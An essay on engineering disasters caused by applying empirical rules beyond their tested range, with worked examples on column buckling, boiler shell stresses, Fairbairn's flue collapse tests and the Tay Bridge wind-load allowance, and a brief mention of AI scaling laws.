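# Engineering Disasters from Extrapolating Empirical Rules Beyond Their Tested Range

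## What it means to use a rule beyond its tested range

Engineers learn much of what they know from practice. A builder finds that a wall of a certain thickness stands, or that a boiler made from a certain plate holds its steam, and uses that as a rule for the next job. Builders relied on such rules for centuries, and many remain in use. Some have failed, at times with heavy loss of life, when engineers applied them to something larger, slimmer or more heavily loaded than anything they had built before.

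Four cases have become standard examples. The first is the long series of boiler explosions in nineteenth-century factories, locomotives and steamboats on both sides of the Atlantic. The deadliest destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi near Memphis, Tennessee, on 27 April 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. The Tay Bridge, a railway bridge over the Firth of Tay at Dundee, Scotland, fell on the night of 28 December 1879 with a train on it, killing everyone aboard. At least 59 people died, though an older count puts the toll at about 75. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, collapsed on 7 November 1940, four months after it opened. No person died. The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Two broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954, off Elba on 10 January and near Naples on 8 April,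 killing 56 people.

A related question now arises in artificial intelligence, where developers plan larger models partly from scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data and computing power.

### Rules, ranges and margins

An *empirical rule* is a design rule or formula that people accept because it has worked, not because anyone derived it from an understood cause. For example, many cooks roast poultry for a fixed number of minutes per kilogram. The *tested range* of a rule is the span of sizes, loads and conditions in which people have tried it, which for the cook might be chickens of one to two kilograms in a home oven. *Extrapolation* means using the rule outside that range, say on a ten-kilogram turkey. Heat has to travel from the skin to the middle, and the time this takes grows with the square of the thickness. A turkey with the same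 shape as a two-kilogram chicken and five times the weight therefore needs about three times as long, and a cook who multiplies the time by five dries it out. That error is harmless, but if the rule had left the turkey undercooked instead, the cook could not have known this from the rule alone.

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) sets requirements for the models behind the agency's critical decisions. Its term "domain of validation" is close to "tested range" and means the region of inputs over which a model's results compare well with measurements or another trusted reference. The standard recognises that engineers can run a model outside this region and still get answers.

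A *failure mode* is a distinct physical way something can fail, such as crushing, buckling or cracking. A wooden ruler can take a strong pull from both ends, but it buckles sideways if someone stands it upright and presses down. Pulling and pressing cause different failures that follow different laws, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

The *factor of safety* is the calculated strength of a part divided by the load that engineers expect it to carry. In *Safe Design*, Hansson gives the example of a bridge with a factor of 2, which its designers calculate will resist twice the greatest load it will meet in use. *Safety Factors*, an encyclopedia article, dates the earliest known explicit factors to the 1860s and says engineers now use them to guard against higher loads than foreseen, worse material, imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human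 error. The article classes the first two as variability and the rest as genuine uncertainty. It also advises a separate factor for every mechanism that could threaten the structure, such as permanent bending or fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads. Separate factors matter because each is applied to a calculated strength, and a factor is unreliable if that strength was calculated for the wrong failure mode.

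### Two laws that agree inside the range

Suppose an engineer loads a beam with up to three tonnes and finds that it sags one millimetre per tonne. The measurements fit y = x, where x is the load in tonnes and y is the sag in millimetres, but the true law might be y = x + 0.001x³. At three tonnes the two laws predict 3.000 and 3.027 millimetres, a difference of under one per cent, which ordinary measurement scatter would hide. At thirty tonnes they predict 30 and 57 millimetres.

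A thousand more readings inside the tested range, at ordinary precision, would fix the slope of the line more exactly but hardly help the engineer choose between the laws. If the two laws agree completely inside that range, each reading is equally probable under both, so no number of readings can shift the odds between them. A fitted line's error margin doesn't protect against choosing the wrong law either, because it assumes that the line has the right shape. To separate the laws, the engineer needs a test outside the range or some knowledge of the cause.

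Engineers extrapolated in this way during the space shuttle *Columbia*'s final flight in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch, and they used a model called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-shield tiles. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, reports that the foam was 400 times larger than the inputs for which Crater had been validated. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted the result, partly because the model had overestimated the damage in calibration tests with small projectiles, and partly because it ignored a denser layer at the bottom of the tile. They were extrapolating both the formula and their knowledge of its bias. The shuttle broke up on its return and seven astronauts died. According to the accident board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, the critical damage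 was to the leading edge of the wing, not the tiles, so the tile estimate alone did not decide the outcome.

### A steel column, worked through

Column strength is a good example to work through in full, because engineers know why the simple rule goes wrong and can calculate its error exactly.

An exercise on the exam-preparation site SuperTutor involves an upright round steel bar, 50 millimetres in diameter, with both ends free to turn. The steel gives way at a stress of about 250 megapascals (MPa), or 250 newtons per square millimetre. The bar's cross-section is about 1,963 square millimetres, so a short bar would crush under about 491 kilonewtons, the weight of about 50 tonnes. Tests on short bars of various lengths would all give this figure. An engineer could reasonably conclude from them that a column's strength is 250 MPa times its cross-sectional area, whatever its length.

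A long bar fails differently. The Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out the load in the 1740s, and the structural engineer Roberto Leon of Virginia Tech sets out the reasoning in a teaching experiment. Imagine the column already bent very slightly, so that at some height its axis stands a distance y to one side. The load P now acts off-centre and bends the column further, with a turning effect of P times y. The column's stiffness resists, in proportion to how sharply it curves. For small loads stiffness wins and the column straightens. At one critical load the two effects balance exactly and the column can stay bent, and beyond that load it gives way sideways. For a column of length L with ends free to turn, the critical load is

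P = π²EI/L²

Here E is the stiffness of the material, about 200 gigapascals (200,000 MPa) for steel, and I measures how far the cross-section spreads from its centre. Dividing by the area A turns the load into a stress:

σ = π²E/λ²

The *slenderness* λ is the length divided by the radius of gyration r, where r = √(I/A). For a solid round bar, r is a quarter of the diameter, here 12.5 millimetres. Setting π²E/λ² equal to 250 MPa gives λ of about 89, above which the bar buckles before it yields.

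| Length of the 50 mm bar | Slenderness λ | Strength by the short-column rule (MPa) | Strength of an ideal column (MPa) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 20 | 250 | 250 | none |
| 0.75 m | 60 | 250 | 250 | none |
| 1.11 m | 89 | 250 | 250 | none |
| 1.57 m | 126 | 250 | 124 | 2.0 times |
| 1.88 m | 150 | 250 | 88 | 2.8 times |
| 2.50 m | 200 | 250 | 49 | 5.1 times |

At a slenderness of 150 the rule overstates the strength almost threefold. An engineer who applies a factor of safety of 2 will allow a stress of 125 MPa, or a load of about 245 kilonewtons. The bar buckles at about 172 kilonewtons, which is 70 per cent of the load the engineer believes is safe. The factor of 2 would have been ample for bad steel or a somewhat heavy load, but it is too small to cover the error from assuming the wrong failure mode.

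The boundary is more gradual than the table suggests. In Leon's procedure, aluminium bars between 8 and 72 inches long are loaded in a testing machine. The long ones follow Euler's curve, while the results for shorter ones depart from it and approach the strength of the metal itself. Arora and Wang's course notes on structural design place a third failure mode between the other two, in which the column buckles after parts of it have begun to yield. Slight crookedness and stresses left over from manufacture lower the strength in this middle region, so the short-column rule starts to become inaccurate somewhat before 89.

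The example shows that a designer can leave the tested range without using any unfamiliar dimension, and the same can happen in much less tidy cases. Suppose the engineer has tested many 50-millimetre bars, all short, and many columns nearly two metres tall, all 200 millimetres thick. The new bar's thickness and height are then both familiar, but its slenderness, which is what matters, is not, because the tall columns had a λ below 40. An engineer who doesn't know about buckling has no reason to calculate λ, and so cannot tell that the new bar is outside the tested range.

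A stronger steel also shortens the range in which the rule holds, because Euler's formula includes the steel's stiffness but not its strength, and strong steels are hardly stiffer than weak ones. Leon puts the crossing point at 75.6 for a steel that yields at 50,000 pounds per square inch (about 345 MPa), while Steel Calculator's *EN 1993 Column Buckling*, a guide to the European design code, gives 93.9 for a 235 MPa steel. If the engineer replaces the 250 MPa steel with one of 500 MPa, the strength calculated from the rule doubles, but the slender bar still buckles at 88 MPa, so the overstatement rises from a factor of 2.8 to 5.7.

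Euler's formula also has limits. At a slenderness of 20, it gives a strength of 4,935 MPa, about twenty times what the steel can bear. But its derivation assumes that the material is elastic, so an engineer who reads it can see why the formula stops applying once the steel yields. If the short-column rule is known only from test results, it has no such stated assumptions.

### Why size alone can make a sound design unsound

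The simplest argument about enlargement goes back to Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), in a passage reprinted in Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling*. The dialogue opens with talk of the Venetian shipyard, where an old workman has said, correctly, that big ships need heavier props at launching because they may break under their own weight. Sagredo, an educated Venetian, thinks this is superstition. He argues that mechanics rests on geometry, and a triangle has the same properties at any size, so a large machine with the proportions of a sound small one ought to be equally sound. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, answers: "the larger the machine, the greater its weakness."

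Enlarging a structure increases its weight faster than its strength. If every dimension is multiplied by k, the cross-sectional areas that determine the strength of its posts grow by a factor of k², while its volume and weight grow by k³. Scientific American's *388 years ago, Galileo worked out why human giants can't exist* gives the example of k = 10, which makes the structure a hundred times as strong and a thousand times as heavy. Every square centimetre of material then carries ten times as much weight as before. The stress in a beam from its own weight also grows by a factor of k, because the bending effect of that weight grows by k⁴ and the beam's resistance to bending by k³.

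A structure's margin of safety against its own weight shrinks as it is scaled up, even if the material, proportions and workmanship stay the same. If a stone tower's weight stresses the stone at its base to a twentieth of its crushing strength, the factor of safety is 20. A copy twice the size has a factor of 10, a copy ten times the size has a factor of 2, and at twenty times the size the stone at the base is about to crush. Galileo proved that for any given shape and material, exactly one size can just bear its own weight, while every larger copy breaks and every smaller one has strength to spare.

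A designer can exceed the size limit by changing the proportions, but this adds weight. Galileo's next proposition implies that if a horizontal cylinder can only just support itself, one three times as long must be nine times as thick to do the same. It would weigh 243 times as much, whereas a cylinder enlarged with the same proportions would weigh 27 times as much. Changing the surroundings also changes the limit. Galileo remarks that a very big ship that floats safely with its cargo would probably fall apart on dry land, so a structure's tested range includes how it is supported as well as its size.

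Engineers have been able to read about this for nearly four centuries. Yet Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering failure, writes in *Vitruvius's Auger and Galileo's Bones* (2012) that perhaps no design principle is so well known and so often forgotten as the effect of size. In *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), he attributes this forgetting partly to designers growing bolder after a run of successes, and cites Sibly's 1977 study of large metal bridge failures as support.

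### Three ways extrapolation fails

A known effect can grow faster than the designer assumed. For example, doubling the span of a bookshelf made from the same plank, with books spread evenly along it, multiplies the sag in the middle by sixteen. Self-weight in Galileo's argument is another example. This kind of error is the easiest to deal with, because the designer already knows about the effect and needs only the right power of the length.

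An effect that the designer ignored can also become dominant, as buckling does in the steel column. Buckling has no influence on the results for short bars, so every test on them supports leaving it out. According to *Lighter, bigger, taller, longer*, a notice from the building-control organisation LABC, the British Standing Committee on Structural Safety counts a structure as large when its dimensions introduce effects that engineers do not understand well, or make secondary effects troublesome. Whether a structure counts as large therefore depends on what engineers know as well as on its size.

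Finally, the test may not have represented the product. A one-tenth model of a bridge in the same material bears only a tenth of the stress from its own weight, so even if it stands for years, that is little evidence that the full-sized bridge will. The mismatch can be much harder to see. *Columbia* carried bolt catchers, devices that trap the fragments of the explosive bolts holding the booster rockets to the fuel tank. According to Spaceflight Now's text of the accident findings, NASA certified them by testing similar but not identical catchers and extending the results by analysis, without testing the hardware that flew. When the board had a small sample of the flight version tested, the catchers fell short of the required margin.

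## Boiler explosions after the move to high-pressure steam

In the late eighteenth century James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton built the leading steam engines, which ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), at most about half the pressure in a modern car tyre. These engines did much of their work by condensing steam to leave a partial vacuum, so that the atmosphere pushed the piston, and their boilers had to withstand little pressure. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten, 1872) describes early boilers of copper or cast iron, with tops of lead or even wood, in whatever shape was easiest to make. Some crumpled inwards when the pressure inside fell below atmospheric pressure. Builders learned from this work which materials and shapes would hold steam, but only at pressures up to about 15 psi.

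Higher pressure would have made the engines more powerful and cheaper to run. Watt opposed it because he thought the danger of explosion unacceptable, according to Nancy Leveson's comparison of early steam engines with computer software (IEEE PSES, *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed engines without a condenser, in which steam pushed the piston directly. Watt campaigned against these engines and slowed their adoption in England, while Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were exaggerating his accidents. Watt was right about the danger, but other engineers had a reason to discount his warnings because he was a competitor.

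In 1815 a cast-iron boiler exploded in London because one side of the casting was too thin. Marten reports that a parliamentary committee responded in 1817 by recommending wrought iron, inspection, testing and two safety valves on each boiler, set to open at a third of the test pressure.

High-pressure engines became standard on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other "western rivers" of the United States. They were light enough for boats in shallow water, strong enough for swift currents, and cheap to build and repair. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) puts their pressures at 50 to 125 psi at first and above 200 by the mid-1850s. The engineer William Fairbairn wrote in *On the Resistance of Tubes to Collapse* (1858) that pressures in Britain had generally risen from 10 psi to 50, and in some cases to 150, but that knowledge of how to build boilers had not kept pace.

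Engineers quickly learned how steam acts in a cylinder and how strong the engine's parts had to be, but according to the IEEE PSES article, they understood little about how pressure built up in a boiler, how corrosion weakened it or why it exploded. Explosions also destroyed much of the evidence. Fairbairn thought investigators had often mistaken the cause because debris covered the site, and Marten warned that they easily confused the first tear with the damage that followed.

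### The stress in a boiler shell

Steam stretches the wall of a cylindrical boiler, much as air stretches a balloon. Imagine a length ℓ of the boiler, cut lengthwise into two half-pipes. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to its pressure p times the flat area between them, which is 2r × ℓ for a boiler of radius r. Two strips of wall hold them together, each with an area of t × ℓ, where t is the thickness of the plate. If the stress in the wall is σ, the forces balance when 2σtℓ = 2prℓ, which gives

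σ = pr/t

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the typical western river boiler as a cylinder 42 inches across and about 32 feet long, made of quarter-inch wrought iron. Its radius is 84 times the thickness of its wall, so each psi of steam pressure puts 84 psi of stress into the plate.

Fairbairn gives the strength of boiler plate as 51,520 psi and reports that a seam with a single row of rivets has only 56 per cent of the strength of solid plate. The last column of the table is for a boiler with such a seam, where corrosion has removed a third of the thickness and overheating has halved the strength of the iron. The figures for corrosion and heat are illustrative assumptions.

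| Steam pressure (psi) | Stress in sound plate (psi) | Factor of safety, solid plate | Factor of safety, riveted seam | Factor of safety, corroded and overheated seam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 840 | 61 | 34 | 11 |
| 100 | 8,400 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 150 | 12,600 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

At 10 psi the damaged boiler still has eleven times the strength it needs, but at 150 psi it bursts. An owner who had run such boilers at low pressure for years could have concluded, correctly for those pressures, that a little rust or an overheated plate did no harm.

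The iron used in boilers often fell short of Fairbairn's figure. Bernhardt reports that makers sometimes sold poor plate under a false quality stamp, and that some boilers were so thin that onlookers could see the sides "pant" as the engine's valves opened and closed.

Low pressure did not guarantee safety either. The formula applies to cylinders, but many low-pressure boilers had flat sides or bottoms, which flexed with every change of pressure until they cracked at the edges. Langlois and colleagues note that, before 1832, explosions of low-pressure boilers, mostly in the eastern states, injured more people than those of high-pressure boilers.

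In 1866 Marten presented British engineers with records of 1,046 boiler explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could assign a cause to 649 of them. He attributed 137 to excessive pressure, often because someone had wedged or overloaded the safety valve, 145 to wear and corrosion, 125 to faulty construction or neglected repairs, 119 to the collapse of internal tubes, and 114 to low water or deposits that kept water off the plates. Marten warned that many of these attributions were probably wrong. Still, by his count, about four in five of the explained explosions had causes other than excessive pressure, and he thought boilers far more often weakened until they could no longer bear their ordinary load.

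### Why boats exploded at landings

In a western boiler, hot gases from the fire passed through two large tubes, called flues, that ran through the water from end to end. Water carries heat away from the iron and keeps it from getting much hotter than the water. If the water level drops far enough to expose the top of a flue, the gases inside can heat the iron red-hot and soften it until the steam pressure crushes the flue. According to Bernhardt, river boilers typically had only one inch of water above the flues, compared with six or seven inches in low-pressure boilers and about fourteen in locomotives.

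Langlois and colleagues report that steamboat boilers exploded overwhelmingly at or near docks. The boat's main shaft drove the pumps that fed the boilers, so the pumps stopped whenever the boat did. The crew kept the fires going during a stop because raising steam again would have taken time, so the water boiled away and was not replaced. Rivermen knew from experience that explosions tended to happen when the water was low, but they did not know why.

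The solution was a pump with its own drive, which could feed the boilers while the boat stood still. Rivermen called it the "doctor" because it cured the boilers' ills, and it came into wide use shortly before 1852. The pump kept the iron cool, as assumed in the strength calculation, but did not strengthen the shell.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

On 24 February 1830 a boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham agreed to pay for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, at an estimated cost of $1,500. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache led the work, which ran from 1831 to 1836.

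Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the two boilers used in the experiments. One was a glass cylinder with brass ends, 14 inches long and 8 inches across. The glass let the experimenters compare the true water level with the gauge reading. The other boiler was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers for the steam and the water.

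The Institute found that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which many people had blamed for the explosions. When the experimenters injected water into hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. This was evidence against another theory, that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam so quickly that the pressure burst the shell.

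Western steamboat men also thought that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The committee gradually raised the pressure in test boilers at an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, and the boilers exploded just as violently.

An owner who believed that exploding gas or flash steam had burst his boiler had no reason to doubt the thickness of the plate or the pressure he normally used. Marten thought these theories caught on because the destruction seemed too great for ordinary steam. Water did flash to steam, but only after the boiler had ruptured. Marten explained that the first tear releases the pressure on the water, which is already far above its normal boiling point, so much of it turns to steam at once and drives the wreckage apart. By Bernhardt's figures, a cubic foot of water at 60 to 70 psi holds about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

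The Institute also found a fault in the safety plugs that French law required on steamboat boilers. The plugs were made of a fusible alloy, which was meant to melt at a chosen temperature and release steam or sound an alarm. As the alloy softened, steam pressure could squeeze out some of its ingredients, leaving a different mixture that no longer protected the boiler reliably. To prevent this, Bache enclosed the alloy in a metal tube that exposed it to the heat but not the pressure.

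A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures. Together the two groups supplied much of what the shell calculation lacked, but few boatmen heard of their findings. Langlois and colleagues say the Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. Ten years later, the Commissioner of Patents circulated long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. As late as 1866, an English jury blamed a boiler explosion in Leicester on exploding gases, but Marten traced it to an opening that had weakened the shell.

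### Fairbairn's flues

Flues could also fail when the iron was cool and well covered with water. Steam presses on a flue from outside, so its wall is in compression and can buckle like the slender column in the previous section. If the flue is slightly out of round, this pressure makes the flat places flatter, whereas pressure from inside would push it back towards a circle.

Fairbairn found that engineers treated it as "an undisputed axiom" that a flue's length had no effect on its strength. They also believed that flues were considerably stronger than the shell around them. The belief about length is nearly correct for a shell under internal pressure. When Fairbairn burst two lead pipes, one about twice as long as the other, they gave way at 374 and 364 psi. Nobody had checked the belief for flues. He became suspicious when he tested some large boilers and saw that flues 35 feet long lost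 their shape at a lower pressure than similar ones 25 feet long.

He had a cast-iron cylinder made, eight feet long with walls two inches thick. He fixed thin iron tubes inside it, each closed at both ends except for a pipe that let air out, then pumped water into the space around each tube until the tube collapsed. The tubes in the first series were four inches across and 0.043 inches thick.

| Length of the four-inch tube | Pressure at collapse (psi) |
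|---|---|
| 19 inches | 170 and 137 |
| 38 and 40 inches | 65 and 65 |
| 60 inches | 43 |
| 60 inches, with two stiffening rings | 140 |

Doubling the length roughly halved the strength. The rings divided the last tube into three short ones and made it about three times as strong. After testing other diameters and thicknesses, Fairbairn arrived at the formula

P = 806,300 t^2.19 / (LD)

where P is the collapsing pressure in psi, t the thickness in inches, L the length in feet and D the diameter in inches. The power of 2.19 came from fitting the results, so this was itself an empirical rule, though one with stated limits. He offered it for tubes between 1.5 feet and probably 10 feet long.

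The old assumption overstated the safety of the boilers that had made Fairbairn suspicious. They were seven feet across, with shells and flues of the same three-eighths-inch plate, and were designed to work at 40 psi. By Fairbairn's figures such a shell would burst at about 303 psi, a factor of safety of more than 7. The longer flues gave way at 97 psi, so the true factor was 2.4. Thickening the shell would not have made the boilers stronger, and Fairbairn recommended fitting rigid rings to the flues instead. He also advised builders to stop overlapping the plates at the seam, because a lap joint pushed the tube slightly out of round. In one pair of tests, it reduced the collapsing pressure from 378 to 262 psi.

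Engineers then carried Fairbairn's formula past its limits. According to Carman (1917), in *The Collapse of Short Thin Tubes*, it was the only formula they had for nearly fifty years, and they generally assumed that it applied to tubes of every length. Carman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, collapsed about 150 tubes, mostly of steel and brass. Up to a length of about six diameters, the strength of the metal tubes fell with length roughly as Fairbairn had said. Beyond that it levelled off, because the ends were already too far away to support the middle. The formula gives a tube twelve diameters long half the strength of one six diameters long, but the real difference is small. Extrapolating it therefore underestimated the strength of long flues, which wasted iron but did not make the flues dangerous.

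Carman's six diameters may not be general either, since he measured tubes no more than three inches across. The flues in Fairbairn's two large boilers were about seven and ten diameters long, and the longer flues were still clearly weaker. In 1913 the mathematician R. V. Southwell had worked out from the theory of elasticity that strength levels off at a greater length in tubes with relatively thin walls. With a constant that another experimenter, Gilbert Cook, had fitted to steel tubes, Southwell's expression gives a length of about eighteen diameters for flues like Fairbairn's. Carman's measurements did not agree with Southwell's theory, but he accepted that reliable results for very thin-walled tubes would require larger tubes than he could test.

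### The death toll and the steamboat laws

Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain, counted 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1818 and 1848, which killed 2,563 people in total. Bernhardt considers this slightly exaggerated and cites a later review by David Denault that found 2,221 deaths over roughly the same period.

The explosion of the *Moselle* near Cincinnati in April 1838, which killed at least about 150 people, persuaded the House of Representatives to accept regulation. That July, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required boiler inspections every six months but prescribed no test. The inspector's only income from the work was a five-dollar fee from the owner for each visit. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages. Crews also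 had to open the safety valve when the boat stopped, which kept the pressure down but let the boiler keep losing water while its feed pump was idle.

In August 1852, Congress passed a much stronger law, despite opponents' argument, reported by the Senate Committee on Commerce in 1840, that owners would not neglect safety because accidents cost them money. The law required a yearly *proof test*, a single loading above the working load, meant to show that a structure is strong enough. Inspectors filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working pressure. For a new 42-inch boiler of quarter-inch plate, the working limit was 110 psi and the test pressure was 165 psi. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one, and no new high-pressure boiler could be rated above 110 psi.

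The margin was thin by Fairbairn's standards. His table set the safe pressure at a sixth of the bursting pressure, or about 67 psi for the same boiler. A boiler could also pass the test after its riveted seams had lost half their strength, and then run for a year before the next test. Testing a boiler full of water could not show what would happen when the water was low. To address that danger, the act required a feed supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not" and at least four inches of water above the flues. It also required gauges, fusible alloys and iron plate stamped with its quality, and it authorized inspectors to license engineers.

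Crews did not always respect the limit. Bernhardt finds that boats commonly ran at 175 to 200 psi and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. Those pressures were higher than the pressure at which inspectors had tested new boilers. The Treasury also had the Evans safety guard, a fusible-alloy alarm, installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Engineers resented it as a nuisance that took control away from them, and it was out of use by the early 1860s.

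The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, a far larger gap than the difference in population would explain.

### Whether the technology was out of control

The usual account is that steamboats grew steadily more dangerous until the government intervened. Langlois and colleagues tested this by dividing explosions and deaths on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

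| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–39 | 27 | 292 |
| 1840–52 | 9 | 87 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell almost fivefold before the 1852 act took effect, while steam pressures were rising. Travel grew faster than the rate fell, from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 1.6 billion in 1850, so the same data imply about four explosions in 1825 and sixteen in 1850. People in the river towns were right that explosions had become more frequent, even though travel had become safer per mile.

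Their statistical analysis showed no detectable effect from the 1838 act, but it did show one from the 1852 act. They estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853. The actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with an estimated rate of 3.7 and an actual rate of 2.2. They think the pressure tests were probably the main reason for the drop, but accept that other changes may have contributed. The dates alone cannot prove that the tests were the main reason, because doctor pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends were all spreading at about the same time.

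Their figures are consistent with a river trade that raised pressures first and learned afterwards, from explosions with passengers aboard, which parts of the old practice no longer held. They make it hard to describe the trade as out of control. Denault, who compiled the data, observed that the first people to use a technology suffer most from its accidents. In 1830, the worst year in the series, the death rate was more than forty times the average for 1853 to 1860.

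## The Tay Bridge and its missing allowance for wind

British bridge engineers in the 1870s had no agreed figure for the sideways force of wind, and they left it out of their calculations for many short railway spans. Thomas Bouch, who was known for building cheaply, also made no special allowance for wind on the Tay Bridge, although it was then the longest bridge in the world.

The Tay Bridge carried a single railway track for nearly two miles on 85 spans, according to the structural engineer Tom Martin in *Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages*. On most spans, trains ran on top of the iron girders. Over the shipping channel, where vessels needed 88 feet of headroom, trains ran inside 13 "high girders". These were 27 feet deep, and most were 245 feet long. Each pier beneath them had six cast-iron columns, held together by horizontal struts and diagonal wrought-iron bars called ties.

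The bridge opened to passengers on 1 June 1878. On the evening of 28 December 1879 a gale was blowing at right angles to it. A train from the south entered the high girders at about a quarter past seven, and all 13 of their spans fell into the river with the train inside.

The old figure of 75 deaths comes from the official inquiry, which started with the 56 tickets for Dundee that railway staff had collected before the crossing and allowed for season-ticket holders, railway employees and people travelling elsewhere. Researchers know of only 59 victims, and some suspect that an early newspaper report counted people twice. Swinfen (2016), in *The Fall of the Tay Bridge*, finds no firm consensus on the number of dead or the cause.

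### Longer girders on narrower piers

No span of the Tay Bridge was unusually long. Trains had been crossing 460-foot spans on the Britannia Bridge in Wales since 1850. Bouch had already built tall iron piers for the Belah viaduct in the Pennines. He first planned brick piers for the Tay, but the rock under the river lay much deeper than the test borings had suggested. As the Open University's *Building the bridge* explains, he changed to an iron frame like Belah's to make the piers lighter. He also spaced them further apart so that he needed fewer.

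| | Belah viaduct (1860) | Tay Bridge, high girders (1878) |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 60 ft | 245 ft |
| Height of pier | 180 ft | 83 ft |
| Width of pier at base | 48 ft | 21 ft 10 in |
| Tiers in each pier | 11 | 7 |
| Diagonal ties resisting sideways force, per pier | 88 | 28 |

A pier supports half of each adjoining span, so it has to resist the wind on the equivalent of one full span. Lengthening the spans from 60 feet to 245 feet multiplies that force by about four, even if the girders stay the same depth. Longer girders usually have to be deeper, which increases the force further.

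Longer girders also put more weight on a pier, which helps to stop it toppling, but this weight does not help the diagonal ties that pass the sideways force down from tier to tier. Each Tay pier carried four times the length of girder that a Belah pier did, with half as many ties in each tier. At the same wind pressure, each tie therefore had to carry about eight times as much force from the girders, ignoring differences in girder depth and tie angle. An engineer who compared only the piers' proportions would have seen little wrong, because the Tay piers were about as broad for their height as Belah's.

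### How the wind figure fell to ten pounds

In 1866, for a proposed bridge over the Firth of Forth, Bouch allowed for a wind pressure of 30 pounds per square foot of exposed surface. He used 20 in an early design for the Tay and ended with 10, about 49 kilograms per square metre. According to *Wind Theory*, on Tom Martin's Tay Bridge Disaster Web Pages, this was the lowest value anyone had recommended to him, while French and American engineers were using 40 to 50.

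Bouch had some official support for ignoring the wind. In October 1869 he wrote to William Yolland, chief inspector of railways at the Board of Trade, the government department that approved new lines. He asked whether he had to consider wind on open lattice girders with spans of up to 200 feet, adding that he thought not. *Court of Inquiry Findings*, also on Martin's site, prints Yolland's reply, which agreed with him. The high girders were then meant to span 200 feet, but Bouch later lengthened them to 227 and 245 feet, longer than the spans he had asked about. The exchange also covered only the girders, not the piers that held them up.

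The figure of 10 pounds per square foot came from George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, who advised in 1873 on Bouch's design for a suspension bridge over the Forth. Airy expected pressures of up to 40 pounds in places, but thought 10 a reasonable average over a span of 1,600 feet. The reasoning was sound, because a gust narrower than the span pushes on only part of it. *A Treatise on the Principles and Practice of Dock Engineering* reports later measurements at the Forth that support it. A wind gauge of 300 square feet registered 38.7 per cent less pressure per square foot than one of 1.5 square feet in the same wind.

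But a single gust can cover all of a 245-foot span, which is less than a sixth as long as a 1,600-foot one. Airy told the inquiry that his advice had been only for the Forth and that 40 pounds could act on a whole span of the Tay Bridge. Bouch had extrapolated from large to small, applying an average that was reasonable for a very long span to a much shorter one.

Other British engineers disagreed widely about how much wind pressure to design for. Those who testified at the inquiry favoured figures from 20 to 50 pounds per square foot. Benjamin Baker, who later designed the Forth Bridge, preferred 28, but said that in 15 years of looking he had never seen wind overturn a structure able to resist 20. The dock treatise gives 40 as the recognised British maximum before 1879, but two of the inquiry's three members could find no understood rule.

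It is unclear how carefully Bouch calculated the effect of the wind. His assistant, Allan Stewart, said they had designed for 20 pounds with the usual margin, while Bouch said 10. The Open University's *Questions remain and myths persist* notes that nobody produced the original calculations.

### The force needed to overturn a pier

Henry Law, the inquiry's engineering adviser, published enough dimensions in an appendix issued by the Board of Trade in 1880 to show how much the choice of pressure mattered. With a train over the pier, the wind meets the equivalent of 3,750 square feet of girder and train, after Law's deductions for parts that shelter one another. He applied this force at the top of the pier, 80.7 feet above the feet of the columns. The pier itself adds 393 square feet at an average height of 41.8 feet. Each pound per square foot of wind therefore has a turning effect of

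3,750 × 80.7 + 393 × 41.8 ≈ 319,000 foot-pounds

The girders and train stand above the top of the pier, which adds about 45,000 and brings the total to 364,000. The weight of the pier, one span and part of the train holds everything down. Together they weigh about 1,089,000 pounds, and this weight acts midway between the outermost columns, 10.92 feet from the one about which the pier would topple. The resistance to overturning is thus

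1,089,000 × 10.92 ≈ 11.9 million foot-pounds

| Wind pressure (lb per sq ft) | Turning effect with a train (million foot-pounds) | Factor of safety against toppling, with a train | Factor of safety against toppling, without a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
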